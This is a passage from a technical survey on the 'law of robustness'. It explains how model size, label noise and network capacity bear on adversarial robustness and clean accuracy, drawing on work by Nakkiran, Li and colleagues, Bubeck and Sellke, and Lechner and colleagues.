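With σ² = 0.1, R = 0.01, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.06. Without an attack, the same formula gives 0.09, so the guaranteed gap comes from ordinary overfitting to noise rather than from the attack.

*Does Order Matter* then combines this result with a limit on how well smooth functions can match random labels. For the whole class of smooth functions, the lower bound on L is still of order n^(1/d), as it was without an attacker. For functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on the perturbation budget. This makes the guarantee weaker, because the local bound is never of a higher order than n^(1/d) and stops growing with n when the budget is fixed. Neither bound includes the number of parameters.

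### Robust classifiers that small models cannot express

A model can also be too simple to be robust even when there is no noise to fit. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which each coordinate matches the label, +1 or −1, 51% of the time. With 40,000 coordinates, the sign of their sum gives the wrong label for about three inputs in 100,000, but an attacker who changes every coordinate by ½ can easily reverse the sign.

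Among linear classifiers with weights of 0 or 1, the most robust uses a single coordinate and is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack. Choosing it lowers clean accuracy from almost 100% to 51%, even with unlimited data. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding them up removes the loss, as in the binary model of Schmidt and colleagues. The restriction to simple classifiers causes the loss of clean accuracy in this example, whereas the law of robustness does not directly explain such a loss.

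Nakkiran's second example has the same structure as the lookup problem of Prach and Lampert. Once an attacker erases the one coordinate that reveals the label, a classifier must compute the label from a string of random bits, which can take time exponential in the number of bits. Prach and Lampert use their problem to show that a learner can have too few examples, but Nakkiran's obstacle remains even when the learner knows the distribution.

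In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for the size of ReLU networks. If the classes are well separated, a network with about nd parameters can classify all n training examples correctly under attack. But low robust error on new data can require a network whose size is exponential in d, even if a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly.

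Their construction places inputs at the points of a regular grid and shifts each one slightly above or below a plane. The label is the side of the plane, so a standard classifier needs only one coordinate. An attack can push any input across the plane but not to another grid point. A robust classifier must therefore store the side for each grid point. With ten grid points along each of ten directions, it must store ten billion sides. A network's VC dimension grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so a small network cannot produce every pattern of sides, and for some patterns it fails on a constant share of the inputs.

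If the data lie on a curved surface of dimension k, the required size can still grow exponentially, but in k rather than d. These are worst cases, though, and photographs are unlikely to resemble a grid with arbitrary labels. The theorem also gives no lower bound on clean error.

### What the law implies for clean accuracy

Bubeck and Sellke also bound ordinary generalisation, the closest of their results to clean accuracy. For functions with Lipschitz constant L on isoperimetric data, training and test loss differ by at most order L√(p/(nd)), up to logarithmic factors and terms that don't depend on p. For WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, √(p/(nd)) is about 0.5, compared with 27 for √(p/n). Smoothness should therefore help a model predict well on unaltered inputs, provided that it can still fit the training data.

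Too few parameters can also reduce clean accuracy, as in the narrow networks of Mądry and colleagues, which could not fit the attacked training images well. WRN-28-10 fits all of these images, but it may still lack the capacity for a robust function that also works on new images, as in the examples of Nakkiran and of Li and colleagues. The law of robustness provides no evidence that it lacks this capacity.

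The law also applies only to models that fit noise. Without noise, a small class of models could contain the true function, which might be smooth and fit the data perfectly. Image datasets do contain some noise, and Wu, Huang and Zhang cite an estimate that about 3.3% of labels in widely used datasets are wrong. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a learner can avoid the law by stopping training once the training error reaches the noise level, and they cite the early-stopping experiments of Rice and colleagues as support. Networks trained on millions of generated images often do not fit them all exactly, in which case the law may not apply to them either.

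In robot learning, larger networks have reduced the harm that adversarial training does to performance, but not enough to make the training worthwhile. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) cited the law as a reason to enlarge a convolutional network that steers a simulated car, from 440,000 to 7.7 million parameters. The larger network performed better under strong adversarial training, as did a vision transformer with 2 million parameters. Across three robot tasks, however, the loss of performance on unaltered inputs was still about ten times the gain in robustness.

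### Why extra parameters can still do harm

The law sets a minimum steepness for any model that fits the noise, and this minimum falls as the model grows. A trained network can be much steeper than the minimum, so its robustness can get worse with size without contradicting the law. Whether robustness gets worse depends on the architecture and on which fit the training method produces. The mixed experimental results on width are therefore compatible with the law.

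The random features models of Hassani and Javanmard, whose robust error can rise with size, differ from the law's setting in another way. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that Hassani and Javanmard's adversarially trained model does not fit the training data exactly. They also measure average robust error, which includes the error on unaltered inputs, whereas the law concerns the model's steepest slope anywhere.

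Having on the order of nd parameters may be necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient. Peter describes a result by Bombari and colleagues that random features models stay sensitive to small input changes at every size, while some networks in the neural tangent kernel regime become robust once they have on the order of nd parameters.
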